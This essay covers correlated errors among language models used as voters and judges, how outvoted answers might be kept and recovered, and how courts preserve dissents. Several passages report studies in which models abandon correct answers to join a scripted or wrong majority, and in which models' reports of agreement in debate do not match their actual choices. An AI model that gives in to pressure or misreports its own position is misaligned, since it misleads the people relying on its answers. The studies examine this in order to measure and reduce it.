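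Cross-model perplexity would suit an archive because it needs only the question, the stored answer and a verifier. When a new model comes out, an operator could use it to score last year's decisions and review the answers with the highest perplexity first. Gorbett and Jana did not try this, and it has the same weakness as the original method, because a new model that has inherited an old mistake will not assign it high perplexity.

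### How often models make the same mistake

Models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option when both got a question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong options. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% for random choice. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested fifteen models and found that those that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

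Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this holds for newer models, they will make fewer mistakes, but comparing them will expose a smaller share of the mistakes that remain. A model used as a judge also overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given.

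The cost of shared mistakes can be expressed as a number of effective votes. If the errors of N voters have an average correlation of ρ, the group carries about as much information as

N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent voters. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a study of competition mathematics, gives the example of eight attempts with a correlation of 0.3, which are worth 2.6 votes. Its remedy, telling each attempt to use a different strategy, did not work.

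Three other studies measured the correlation on different kinds of question. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models for rough estimates of quantities. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The last column shows the formula's result for ten voters with the reported correlation.

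| Study | Voters | Correlation of errors | Ten voters are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | One model, repeated | 0.906 | 1.1 |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | Different models | 0.591 | 1.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | Three commercial models | 0.771 | 1.3 |
| Kohli | Nine models, seven families | 0.391 | 2.2 |

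These correlations are not strictly comparable. Some of the correlation in forecasting arises because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, so surprises probably do not explain all of it.

Choosing models from different companies does not ensure that their errors are independent. In Kohli's panel, the errors of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a correlation of 0.603, compared with 0.437 for the two OpenAI models. Keeping only the best model from each family reduced the panel from 2.18 effective votes to 1.93, because the best models tended to fail on the same hard items. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering also made their errors more alike.

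Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why a lower correlation may achieve so little. Suppose two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂. The rate at which both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong in 0.5% of cases. With a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong in about 2.5% of cases, so comparing their answers would miss roughly half of the better model's errors. A partner whose errors are less correlated can leave the shared error rate unchanged if it is also less accurate. This is roughly what happened in an experiment that used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge claims. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26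 with one type of probe, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, it rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The researchers also devised a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. For example, one can ask both models whether 61 is larger than 72 and, separately, whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, because the claims contradict each other. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, the researchers found that up to 37% of the claims that two models jointly accepted were false, and contradictions alone proved at least 11% false. Half the claims in such a test are false by design, so the rates in ordinary use could be much lower. The check also misses errors that the models make consistently, such as when both accept that 61 is larger and reject that it is smaller.

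### Juries that add almost nothing

Shared errors limit what a vote can add, even when every voter is good. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested sixteen small models as judges of whether a solution was correct. Each judge saw the reference answer and made 64,824 judgments. The best judge, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time. The researchers then took majority votes from all ten possible juries of three drawn from the five best judges. These juries were right between 88.82% and 89.61% of the time.

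The best jury's lead of 0.06 points is smaller than the standard error of about 0.12 points, and that jury was the best of ten attempts. If three judges of this quality erred independently, their majority would be right about 97% of the time. Laddha and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the top judges sharing most of their mistakes. Letting judges criticise one another's verdicts before voting did not help either. The best result with that method was 87.04%, from copies of Qwen3-4B, which scored 87.81% by itself.

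A jury of this kind costs three times as much as its best member and gives practically the same answers.

### Questions with more than one answer

Models can also disagree because the question is ambiguous. "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" can be answered with "anagram" or "dyslexia", and a model that offers both has made no mistake. *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos, 2026) takes this example from AmbigQA, a collection of real questions of which more than half have several plausible answers. It reports that uncertainty scores predicted errors well on clear questions and much less well on ambiguous ones. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) also found that such scores perform close to random on ambiguous questions, and its theoretical argument covers both ensembles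 and repeated samples of one model.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a second predictor to estimate whether a question was ambiguous and used it to correct the uncertainty score. One test question asked how many levels Pac-Man has. There are 256, but the difficulty stops rising after 21, and both numbers count as right. The uncorrected method, which relies on how much the model's answers vary, predicted a 73.8% chance of error, while the corrected method predicted 0.0%. Across TriviaQA, the correction raised the score of semantic entropy from 0.641 to 0.761 for Qwen3-14B, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is a perfect ranking of errors. However, the ambiguity predictor was weak. It gave the Pac-Man question a 0.53 chance of being ambiguous and a question about the number of lines in a sonnet a 0.44 chance.

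Ambiguity can also produce too much agreement. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that questions with many valid answers inflate uncertainty scores, but that questions with missing details often lower them. The model settles on one reading, rarely asks what the user meant, and appears confident. If several models settle on the same reading, they will agree, and their votes won't show that the question had another one.

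An operator can test for ambiguity by rewriting the question. The method in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) generates several clarified versions of a question, has the model answer each one, and treats disagreement between the answers to different versions as a sign of ambiguity. The ice-cube question could become one about fresh water and one about salt water. If a model always answers "stays the same" to the first and "rises" to the second, the entropy of the combined answers is 1 bit. The entropy within each version is zero, so all of the uncertainty comes from the wording. A sensible record for that question would list both answers with the type of water each applies to, and would not mark either as the losing side.

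The calculation that measures disagreement between models therefore also measures ambiguity when clarified versions of the question replace the models. Its value depends on someone thinking of the right clarification. If nobody thinks of salt, for example, it will be missing from both versions of the question.

### What agreement and disagreement justify

In Kohli's results, the majority answer was less reliable when the judges disagreed. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 sentence pairs and right on 90.9% of those. They split on the other 681, where the majority was right 63.1% of the time. These figures imply that the panel made about 280 errors, 251 of them in split votes. Checking every split vote would have caught 90% of the errors but required checking 68% of the questions.

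These proportions will not hold for other work. Kohli deliberately included many sentence pairs on which people disagree, and "right" means matching the majority of 100 human annotators, so some of the errors may be defensible readings. An operator would need to measure the same proportions on a sample of their own questions before setting a threshold.

Within those limits, disagreement justifies keeping the minority's answer and reasoning, and giving some priority to a second look. The majority was still right more often than not, so disagreement is not a reason to change the answer. It is worth checking whether the two sides answered the same question before deciding which is right.

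Agreement between models justifies putting a question lower in the queue, but it should not count as proof, and nine matching votes should not count as nine independent ones. Unanimous verdicts from Kohli's judges were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with the roughly 0.02% expected if the judges had erred independently.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 pairs, so storing the outvoted answers would not have preserved a correct one, even on the 22 of those pairs where the judges gave different wrong answers. In the other 229 or so errors, at least one judge gave the right answer but was outvoted.

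## When the outvoted answer is right

A split vote does not show which side is right. An operator who wants to use outvoted answers needs a way to identify the correct ones, and has to count both the errors this corrects and the right decisions it overturns.

### A classifier trained on discussion logs

In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier for this purpose. They gave 1,754 questions from six benchmarks to GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model first answered alone. In each of two further rounds, it read the others' latest answers, answered again and stated whether it had changed its position and why. A majority vote on the final answers was right 74.3% of the time. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the model in the minority was right on 175 of them.

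The classifier uses 22 features of each split. Ten describe the discussion: how often the models changed position, whether the minority kept its answer throughout, how often each side brought in new arguments, and how many endorsements each side's reasoning received. Four describe the vote, such as how many different answers the models started with. Two of these, the margin and the number of final answers, are the same in every two-to-one split, so they cannot help. The last eight come from GPT-4o, which is given both sides' reasoning but not the correct answer. For instance, it records whether the minority found an error in the majority's logic, and it scores each side's reasoning from 1 to 5.

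LightGBM, a method that combines many small decision trees, turns these features into a probability that the minority is right. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the system switches to the minority's answer. He and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95 on each benchmark. They kept the one with the highest net gain, provided that it left at least 95% of the correct majority answers in place. Net gain is

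(correct flips − wrong flips) ÷ number of questions,

so one wrong flip cancels one correct flip. The denominator includes the questions on which the models agreed. The classifier made 39 correct flips and 9 wrong ones, a net gain of 30 ÷ 1,754, or 1.71 percentage points.

| Rule for split votes | Correct flips | Wrong flips | Net gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the majority's answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
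| Always trust the minority | 175 | 511 | −19.16 |
| GPT-4o reads the whole log and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.37 |
| Threshold on one feature, the difference in reasoning scores | 7 | 3 | +0.23 |
| Logistic regression on the same features | 24 | 12 | +0.68 |
| LightGBM classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 |

GPT-4o rescued more correct answers than the classifier did, but most of its flips count as wrong. He et al. think GPT-4o shares blind spots with the three models. They did not test that explanation, and a stronger judge might do better. The classifier depended much less on GPT-4o, and its net gain was still 1.43 points without the eight features GPT-4o supplied. It relied most on the endorsement counts.

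It did best on arithmetic, with 11 correct flips and no wrong ones on 137 questions. When one model points out another's calculation error, that is easy to see in the log. On common-sense questions, it made three correct flips and two wrong ones.

These gains are probably somewhat overstated. He and colleagues always tested the classifier on questions it had not trained on, but they chose the thresholds using the same predictions on which they reported the gain. One benchmark had only 33 split votes to tune on. With a single threshold for all six benchmarks, also chosen in hindsight, the net gain falls to 1.08 points. Repeating the training with 20 random seeds gave gains between 1.31 and 2.00 points, so the result does not depend on a lucky seed. This is little evidence of how the classifier would perform on new kinds of question. The three models are small and date from 2024 and 2025. An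 operator would also need several hundred split votes with known correct answers to train such a classifier.

### How many errors a kept dissent could repair

The majority was wrong on about 451 of the 1,754 questions. The outvoted model had the right answer on 175 of them, and no model's final answer was right on the other 276 or so. Someone who kept every outvoted answer and always knew when to use it could have corrected at most 39% of the errors. The classifier corrected about 9% of the errors and added nine new ones.

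The ceiling depends on the ensemble. For the fifteen models tested on Colombian law, it was about 90%, partly because of lucky guesses.

He and colleagues' count of 511 wrong flips in the table equals the 686 splits minus the 175 in which the minority was right. It therefore includes splits in which both sides were wrong, where a switch replaces one wrong answer with another and does no harm. The number of such splits is not published, but it cannot exceed about 246. There were 276 errors without a correct dissent, and about 30 of them cannot be such splits because they came from a benchmark with two-option questions, where one side of a split must be right. Even if there were 246 such splits, always trusting the minority would have lost about 5 points.

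The result for GPT-4o as judge is less certain. If at least 25 of its 94 wrong flips only replaced one wrong answer with another, it improved accuracy slightly. How such flips are counted hardly affects the classifier's result, since the classifier made only nine wrong flips. He and colleagues found that the majority answer had been right in six of these and that the other three questions were ambiguous.

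Language models can also do better as judges when they have a narrower task. AgentAuditor, the system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026), arranges the models' reasoning as a tree and examines the points where it diverges. On grade-school arithmetic, it chose the right answer in 65.35% of the cases where only a minority had it, and in 97.28% of the cases where the majority did. At those rates, it corrects more majority-vote errors than it introduces unless correct majorities are more than 24 times as common as correct minorities. On a set of competition problems, the two rates were 81.82% and 91.67%, which lowers the threshold to about 10 times. In the data from He and colleagues, correct majorities were about 7 times as common, although AgentAuditor might perform differently on those questions.

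A recovery rate alone doesn't show whether a method helps. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that a model comparing the candidates' reasoning recovered between 22.01% and 41.43% of outvoted correct answers. In the experiment by He and colleagues, GPT-4o recovered 40% but still had a negative net gain.

### Weighting the voters

Which model dissents can matter more than how many models it disagrees with. Suppose a model that is right 90% of the time disagrees with two models that are each right 60% of the time, on a question with two options. If their errors are independent, the chance that the first model is right and the other two are wrong is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. The chance of the reverse is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. The dissenter is therefore right in 80% of such splits.

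Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, give the general rule. If a model is right with probability x on questions with K options, its vote should have the weight

ln((K − 1)x ÷ (1 − x)).

In the example, the weights are 2.20 for the strong model and 0.41 for each of the others, so the strong model wins. If all the models are equally accurate, the rule reduces to a majority vote.

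Measuring the accuracies requires questions with known answers. Ai and colleagues also looked for a method that doesn't need such questions. They started from a rule designed for human crowds.

### Answers more popular than predicted

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because they knew it as a large and historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Weighting the votes by confidence did not help, since the people who said yes and those who said no were about equally confident. However, those who said yes thought nearly everyone would agree with them, while those who said no expected to be in the minority.

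The "surprisingly popular" rule uses this difference. Each person votes and also predicts how the others will vote, and the winner is the answer that gets more votes than people predicted. Prelec and colleagues explain it with two possible worlds. In the real world, 60% of people say Philadelphia is the capital. In an imaginary world where it is the capital, 90% do. People know both percentages but not which world they live in.

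Suppose they consider the two worlds equally likely before thinking about the question. Someone who then leans towards yes gives the imaginary world a probability of 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%, and so predicts that 78% will say yes (0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 60). Someone who leans towards no gives it a probability of 20% and predicts 66%.

| | Real world | Imaginary world |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 60% | 90% |
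| Average prediction for yes | 73.2% | 76.8% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The majority says yes in both worlds, but the surprisingly popular answer is correct in both. Across 490 test questions on state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and art prices, choosing the surprisingly popular answer led to 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. The reduction was 48% for state capitals but only 14% for general knowledge. The rule depends on somebody having the right information, and it can fail if the crowd's evidence is misleading.

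It also works best with many voters. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) had only three models as markers. The paper replaced the standard comparison of votes and predictions with a variant that averages the models' predicted distributions of marks and picks the likeliest mark.

Ai and colleagues calculated predictions from models' past answers instead of asking the models to predict. They counted how often one model chose an option when another model chose the same or a different one. This requires many questions but no answer key. With these predictions, the surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote.

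The rule can fail with four models and two options. Suppose two of the models are always right and two guess at random. When both guessers are wrong, the vote is tied at 2–2. Because past answers show that the reliable models always agree with each other, the predicted vote is 2.33 for the right answer and 1.67 for the wrong one. The rule picks the wrong answer because it got more votes than predicted, so the predictable agreement between the two best models counts against them.

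Ai and colleagues propose a remedy called inverse surprising popularity, which calculates what each model would have predicted if it had given a different answer. The right answer is then expected to get 1.67 votes, so the 2 votes it received are enough to win.

Ai and colleagues suggest that the original rule fails because it corrects a shared bias that language models have less of than people do. Also, people predicted the votes on the Philadelphia question specifically, whereas the models' predictions are averages over many questions, so they cannot show that one question has a tempting wrong answer.

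The gains on real questions were small. With four of the stronger models tested, a majority vote was right on 89.32% of MMLU exam questions, the inverse rule on 90.01%, and votes weighted by estimated accuracy on 90.37%. The best single model was right on 91.02%, but identifying it required the correct answers.

The main theory assumes that models err independently once the right answer is fixed. If two models often agree because they learned the same mistakes, a method that rewards agreement may reward the mistakes too. On questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the weighted vote did best but was still right only 24.79% of the time, compared with 18.66% for the inverse rule and 17.23% for the majority.

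### Consistency among samples of one model

When all the votes come from one model, the voters differ only in their answers and reasoning. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) took 128 samples per question from the small model Qwen3-1.7B and divided them into 16 groups of eight. Each group votes for its most common answer. A group whose samples agree keeps most of its vote's weight, while one whose samples disagree passes more of it to groups with similar reasoning. Those groups may pass it on again, until all the weight has settled on answers.

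In one philosophy question, ten groups chose a wrong answer and six chose the right one. The ten had reached their answer by unrelated lines of reasoning, while the reasoning of the six was much alike. The final weights were 8.94 for the minority and 7.06 for the majority. Sakai and colleagues derive a simplified condition for such a reversal among n groups:

n × (r₁s₁ − r₂s₂) > the majority's lead in votes.

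Here r is the weight that a side passes on divided by the weight it keeps, and s is the share of the passed-on weight that goes to the other side. The subscript 1 stands for the majority and 2 for the minority. In the example, 16 × (2.49 × 0.534 − 2.06 × 0.481) is about 5.4, which is more than the lead of 4, so the minority wins.

On the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the method was right on 366 questions that the majority got wrong, and wrong on 185 that the majority got right, raising accuracy from 40.7% to 42.2%. Part of this gain arises because the scoring counts every tied majority vote as wrong. The method also fails when a model is more consistent about a wrong answer than about the right one, and Sakai and colleagues found no reliable way to detect this without labels.

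Few correct answers could have been recovered from the outvoted groups in any case. At least one of the 16 groups had the right answer on only 44.7% of the questions, so a group dissented correctly on about 7% of the questions the majority got wrong. Each group's answer was itself chosen by a vote that discarded up to seven samples, so an archive of all 128 samples would contain more correct answers.

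### Models that change their answer during discussion

The 39% ceiling is based only on final answers. If a model was right at first and then joined a wrong majority, its first answer is not among the 175. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) borrows a distinction from social psychology between treating other people's answers as evidence and going along with them under pressure. Final votes alone don't show which of these led a model to change its answer.

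*Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) studied such changes with logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some may do either. Models discussed one character at a time and could then revise their answers. Those that began in a correct majority ended up right more than 97% of the time. When they began in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0%, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of its teams, in only 3.6%.

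Models in a minority were more likely to keep a correct answer than to correct a wrong one. Wu and colleagues interpret this as attachment to the first answer. If they are right, a dissenting model's persistence to the end is only weak evidence that it is correct. They tested a single type of puzzle with clear solutions, and models may behave differently on other subjects.

To measure how much other models influence a model's answer, researchers need to know how often it would change that answer anyway. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, had five copies of GPT-4o answer 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and analysed 1,040 on which the copies disagreed. Each copy answered again under three separate conditions: with no information about the others, with the others' answers, and with their answers and reasoning.

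The model changed 37% of its answers when it had no information about the other copies. Of the answers it had kept, it switched 29.3% to another copy's answer after seeing what the others had chosen. Of these 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. Switches towards the group therefore should not all be counted as losses.

One correct dissenter is also unlikely to persuade the rest. In a further test, the researchers chose which answers GPT-4o saw from four others. GPT-4o answered correctly 5.6% of the time when all four were wrong, 14.0% when one was correct, and 61.2% when two were correct.

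Hao and colleagues then tried to prevent harmful switches by telling the copies most likely to switch to rely on their own judgment. Among these copies, harmful switches fell by 1.4 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.1, with no detectable gain in accuracy. Features of the first answers predicted fairly well which copies would switch, but predicted poorly which switches would do harm. The majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the copies had read one another's reasoning or reconsidered alone, although reading the reasoning used 57% more tokens.

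A model that gives in to a wrong majority may still carry traces of its original reasoning. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions with an unstated middle step, such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?" After the model answered correctly, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. How often the model gave in ranged from 8% of cases for Qwen3.5-4B to 90% for Llama-3.1-8B.

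Ni and Zou then checked whether the original country, Spain, was among the 100 words most strongly represented in the model's internal activity, and compared the result with an unrelated country. When models had given in, Spain (or its equivalent in other questions) appeared more often than the unrelated alternative by 85 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, 24 for Gemma-4-E4B and 22 for Qwen3.6-27B, but by only 3 for Llama. When the researchers hid the model's first answer from the transcript, the difference was between 25 and 43 points in all four models. They describe this as a premise that the model still represents, and do not claim that it is a belief. Hiding the first answer also made Qwen3.5-4B give in on 89% of the questions instead of 8%.

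Models' reports of their own agreement are unreliable in a different way. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, Qian (2026) had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions. The models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to be friendly, and in 9.5% to 19.3% when told to be hostile. Yet in more than 92% of comparisons, a model's final choice was the same as its first. This may be a problem for He and colleagues' classifier, because it relied most on features that count endorsements. If changing the tone of the instructions changes those counts, the classifier may need retraining.

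Larger groups may also be more likely to override correct minorities. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared groups of three and seven models. In the groups of seven, a correct minority answer prevailed over a wrong majority less often (2.50% versus 7.87%), and the group overrode a correct minority answer and ended up wrong more often (17.70% versus 11.37%).

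Storing each model's first answer would preserve the evidence that discussion removes, as well as the correct answers. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026), each model started with some of the facts about a moral dilemma or a news story. After three rounds of discussion, up to 72% of the facts that mattered most to the question no longer appeared in anything the GPT-4.1 models wrote. For Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5, the loss was between 22% and 38%.

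## How courts keep dissents and return to them

Courts kept a record of losing arguments long before AI debates existed. When the judges of an appeal court disagree, those in the minority may write a dissent, an opinion explaining why they would have decided the case differently. In the US Supreme Court, the nine justices vote in private after hearing the lawyers, and a member of the majority drafts the Court's opinion. A justice in the minority may draft a dissent, which others can join. The justices read one another's drafts and revise their own in response, and the Court then publishes all the opinions together.

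The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) is a recent example. The Federal Trade Commission enforces competition and consumer law, and Congress had allowed presidents to fire its commissioners only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Six justices held that this limit violated the Constitution. Chief Justice Roberts's majority opinion is 36 pages long, and Justice Sotomayor's dissent for the other three justices is 49. Each responds to the other's arguments and cites the pages where they appear. Sotomayor also lists questions that the ruling leaves open, such as whether civil servants can keep their protection from dismissal, and predicts "chaos". Anyone who returns to the ruling in ten years can check whether her predictions came true.

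Lower courts have to follow the majority, but a dissent can still affect what they do. *Minority Will?* (England and Clark, 2025) collects judges' explanations of why they write dissents. Justice Brennan described some of his as damage control, meant to show lower courts and lawyers how narrowly they could read a ruling. Justice Scalia called the prospect of a dissent "a sure cure for laziness" because he thought it made the majority's author work harder.

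### Courts that forbid dissents

The Court of Justice of the European Union publishes a single judgment in each case. Its statute keeps the judges' deliberations secret, so outsiders can't learn who disagreed, or whether anyone did. This is partly to protect the judges, who serve six-year terms that the member states' governments can renew. Judges who openly voted against their own government might not be reappointed. The single judgment is also meant to support the court's authority, because a published dissent would give national courts in 27 countries a rival reading to choose from.

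The European Court of Human Rights, a separate institution, does let its judges publish dissents. They serve nine-year terms and cannot be reappointed, so they have less to fear from their governments.

The EU court has a partial substitute for dissents. In many cases an advocate general, a member of the court who has no vote, publishes a reasoned opinion before the judges rule. If the judges reject it, the losing argument remains available. But because the advocate general writes first, the opinion can't respond to the judges' reasoning the way a dissent can.

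In the U.S. Supreme Court's early years, each justice wrote a separate opinion. The Court gave this up early in the nineteenth century, partly to make the law clearer. Smelcer (2015) argues in *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court* that the justices then held back dissents when public support for the Court was low or other branches of government threatened it. This restraint largely disappeared after the 1930s.

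These reasons for secrecy concern the judge's safety and the court's standing, not the quality of the minority's argument. An operator of AI judges could publish one answer and keep the dissent in an internal file, so users would get a clear ruling and the dissent could still be reviewed later.

### Dissents that judges never write

Even where judges are allowed to dissent, they often don't. Epstein, Landes and Posner (2011), in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent*, call this dissent aversion and explain it by what a judge loses and gains by dissenting. Writing a dissent takes time and makes work for colleagues, who often revise the majority opinion to answer it. In a sample of rulings from the federal courts of appeals, majority opinions were about 20% longer when a judge dissented. Colleagues who resent the extra work may be less willing to support the dissenter's own opinions later. The benefit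 to the dissenter is a small chance of influencing the law.

If this account is right, judges should dissent less when their caseload is heavy, because they have less time, and when their court is small, because they sit with the same colleagues more often. Data from the courts of appeals fit both predictions.

One of their worked examples shows how much disagreement could stay hidden. A court has twelve judges, five appointed by Republican presidents and seven by Democratic presidents, and three judges picked at random hear each case. Suppose a judge who sits with two appointees of the other party disagrees with them 40% of the time but writes a dissent in only a quarter of those cases. About 80% of panels are mixed, so a judge disagrees in about 32% of all cases, but readers see a dissent in only 8%.

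That is close to the real figure of 7.8% in a sample of 1,025 published rulings from 1989 to 1991. But the match doesn't confirm the assumptions, because judges who disagreed less often but spoke up more often when they did would produce the same number.

In the Supreme Court, by contrast, 62% of sampled cases had a dissent. Part of the difference is that nine judges are more likely to disagree than three. If each judge independently favours the party that appealed with probability p, and a disagreement leads to a dissent with probability d, the chance of at least one dissent among n judges is

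d × (1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ).

With p at 0.5, moving from three judges to nine raises the expected dissent rate from 0.75d to 0.996d. The increase is larger when most judges lean the same way, but it never exceeds a factor of three, and the actual gap is a factor of eight. Greater willingness to dissent may explain the rest. Harder cases may also explain some of it, since the Supreme Court mostly chooses its cases and tends to pick questions that have divided other judges.

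Some judges also change sides before a decision is published. In the Supreme Court's 1969 to 1985 terms, at least one justice switched after the first vote in 36.6% of cases, usually to join the majority, according to a study cited by Epstein and colleagues. Justice White moved to the majority in 22.5% of the cases in which he had first voted with the minority, and moved the other way in 3.3%. The model judges in Carro and colleagues' uniform panels showed a similar lean towards the majority.

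Published dissents may be a poor sample of judges' disagreements. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a judge who can show that the majority has distorted the facts or the precedents will often win a compromise just by threatening to say so in public. If so, the strongest objections would change the ruling without being published as dissents.

A court's dissent rate can also change quickly. In March 2026 the legal news site Above the Law reported a sharp fall in dissents at the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that hears US patent cases. It quoted an analysis by the patent law blog Patently-O of almost 5,000 opinions issued since 2004. Judge Pauline Newman, who had dissented hundreds of times, stopped receiving cases in 2023 after colleagues questioned her fitness, though she maintains that she is fit to serve. In 2024 and 2025 the court's dissent rate was about half what it had previously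 been on panels without her, so her absence alone can't explain the fall. Patently-O suggests that her colleagues may have become more cautious, but two years of easier cases could also have lowered the rate. An operator who sees AI judges disagree less often likewise can't tell from the rate alone whether the judges have changed or the cases have become easier.

### How often later majorities cite a dissent

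Hinkle and Nelson (2017), in *How to Lose Cases and Influence People*, counted how often Supreme Court majorities cite earlier dissents. According to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight*, a summary of the study, the justices wrote 5,795 dissents from 1937 to 2014, and later majorities cited 923 of them (15.9%) at least once without criticism. The share will probably grow, because the most recent dissents had had little time to be cited.

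A court can cite a dissent without adopting its position. In *Slaughter*, Roberts quotes a 1952 dissent in which Justice Jackson mocked the word "quasi" as a cover for confused thinking. Jackson was writing about an FTC order against a roofing manufacturer, not about whether a president could fire commissioners. Roberts used the line because it suited his argument. A count like Hinkle and Nelson's would give this quotation the same weight as a case in which the Court accepted a dissenter's whole position.

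Hinkle and Nelson expected later judges to cite the dissents they remembered, so they tested for memorable language. They counted words that express emotion, adjusting the list for ordinary legal terms such as "complaint". They also counted distinctive words, defined as the rarest tenth of the Court's vocabulary. Justice Ginsburg's remark that striking down part of a voting law was like throwing away an umbrella in a rainstorm contained two of these. Later majorities more often cited dissents that contained more negative emotion or more distinctive words. Neither positive emotion nor omitting "respectfully" from the customary closing "I respectfully dissent" made a significant difference.

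Justices may write more vividly about important cases, which later courts have more reason to revisit, so these results don't show that vivid writing causes citation. But if judges cite vivid dissents more because they remember them better, they may overlook dissents that are dull but correct. An archive could avoid this problem, because a search by subject would find a dull objection as easily as a witty one.

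The content of a dissent also matters. Smelcer studied cases in which the Supreme Court overruled one of its own decisions, where it is most likely to cite the old dissent. Dissents that were easier to read and better grounded in precedent were more likely to be cited and discussed. *Intracourt Dialogue* (2020) examined whether majorities respond to dissents in the same case, and found that they were more likely to discuss those that had a negative tone, reasoned formally, cited many of the Court's precedents and won support from justices of differing ideologies. In *When Dissents Matter*, Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward (2023) traced the influence of past dissents on later majorities and drew on the justices' private papers. They conclude that majorities engage with dissents that seriously threaten their opinions, and that careful arguments can persuade them.

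### Three dissents whose positions prevailed

**Black in *Betts v. Brady* (1942).** Smith Betts, a poor farm worker on trial for robbery in Maryland, asked for a lawyer and didn't get one. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction six to three, ruling that states had to provide lawyers only when special circumstances would make a trial without one unfair. Justice Black argued in dissent that anyone facing a serious charge who was too poor to hire a lawyer should be given one. He included a survey that listed 35 states as already providing lawyers in such cases.

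In 1962 Clarence Gideon, a Florida prisoner convicted of breaking into a poolroom, sent the Court a handwritten petition making the same complaint. The justices told both sides to argue whether *Betts* should stand. In *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963) they overruled it unanimously, and Black wrote the opinion. At his retrial Gideon had a lawyer, and the jury acquitted him.

By 1963 the Court had more experience with the *Betts* rule, though the Constitution's text on this point had not changed. Justice Harlan noted in *Gideon* that he could find no case since 1950 in which the Court had reviewed a defendant's circumstances and decided he didn't need a lawyer. Opinion among the states had also shifted, with twenty-two asking the Court to overrule *Betts* and only two supporting Florida. Most of the justices had joined the Court since *Betts*. The majority thought *Betts* had been wrong from the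 start, however, so these changes explain why the Court corrected the error in 1963 rather than how the error arose.

**O'Connor in *Akron* (1983).** Since *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court had subjected abortion restrictions to its most demanding test, strict scrutiny. When the Court struck down several restrictions in Akron, Ohio, Justice O'Connor proposed in dissent that judges apply that test only to restrictions that placed an undue burden on the woman's decision. She also predicted that medical progress would upset *Roe*'s timetable, which depended on when a fetus could survive outside the womb.

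In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), O'Connor and two newer justices made undue burden the governing test. By then a fetus could sometimes survive outside the womb at 23 or 24 weeks, compared with about 28 in 1973. But the change in the Court's membership was decisive. England and Clark count four retirements in the nine years between *Akron* and *Casey*, and all four retired justices had voted against O'Connor in *Akron*.

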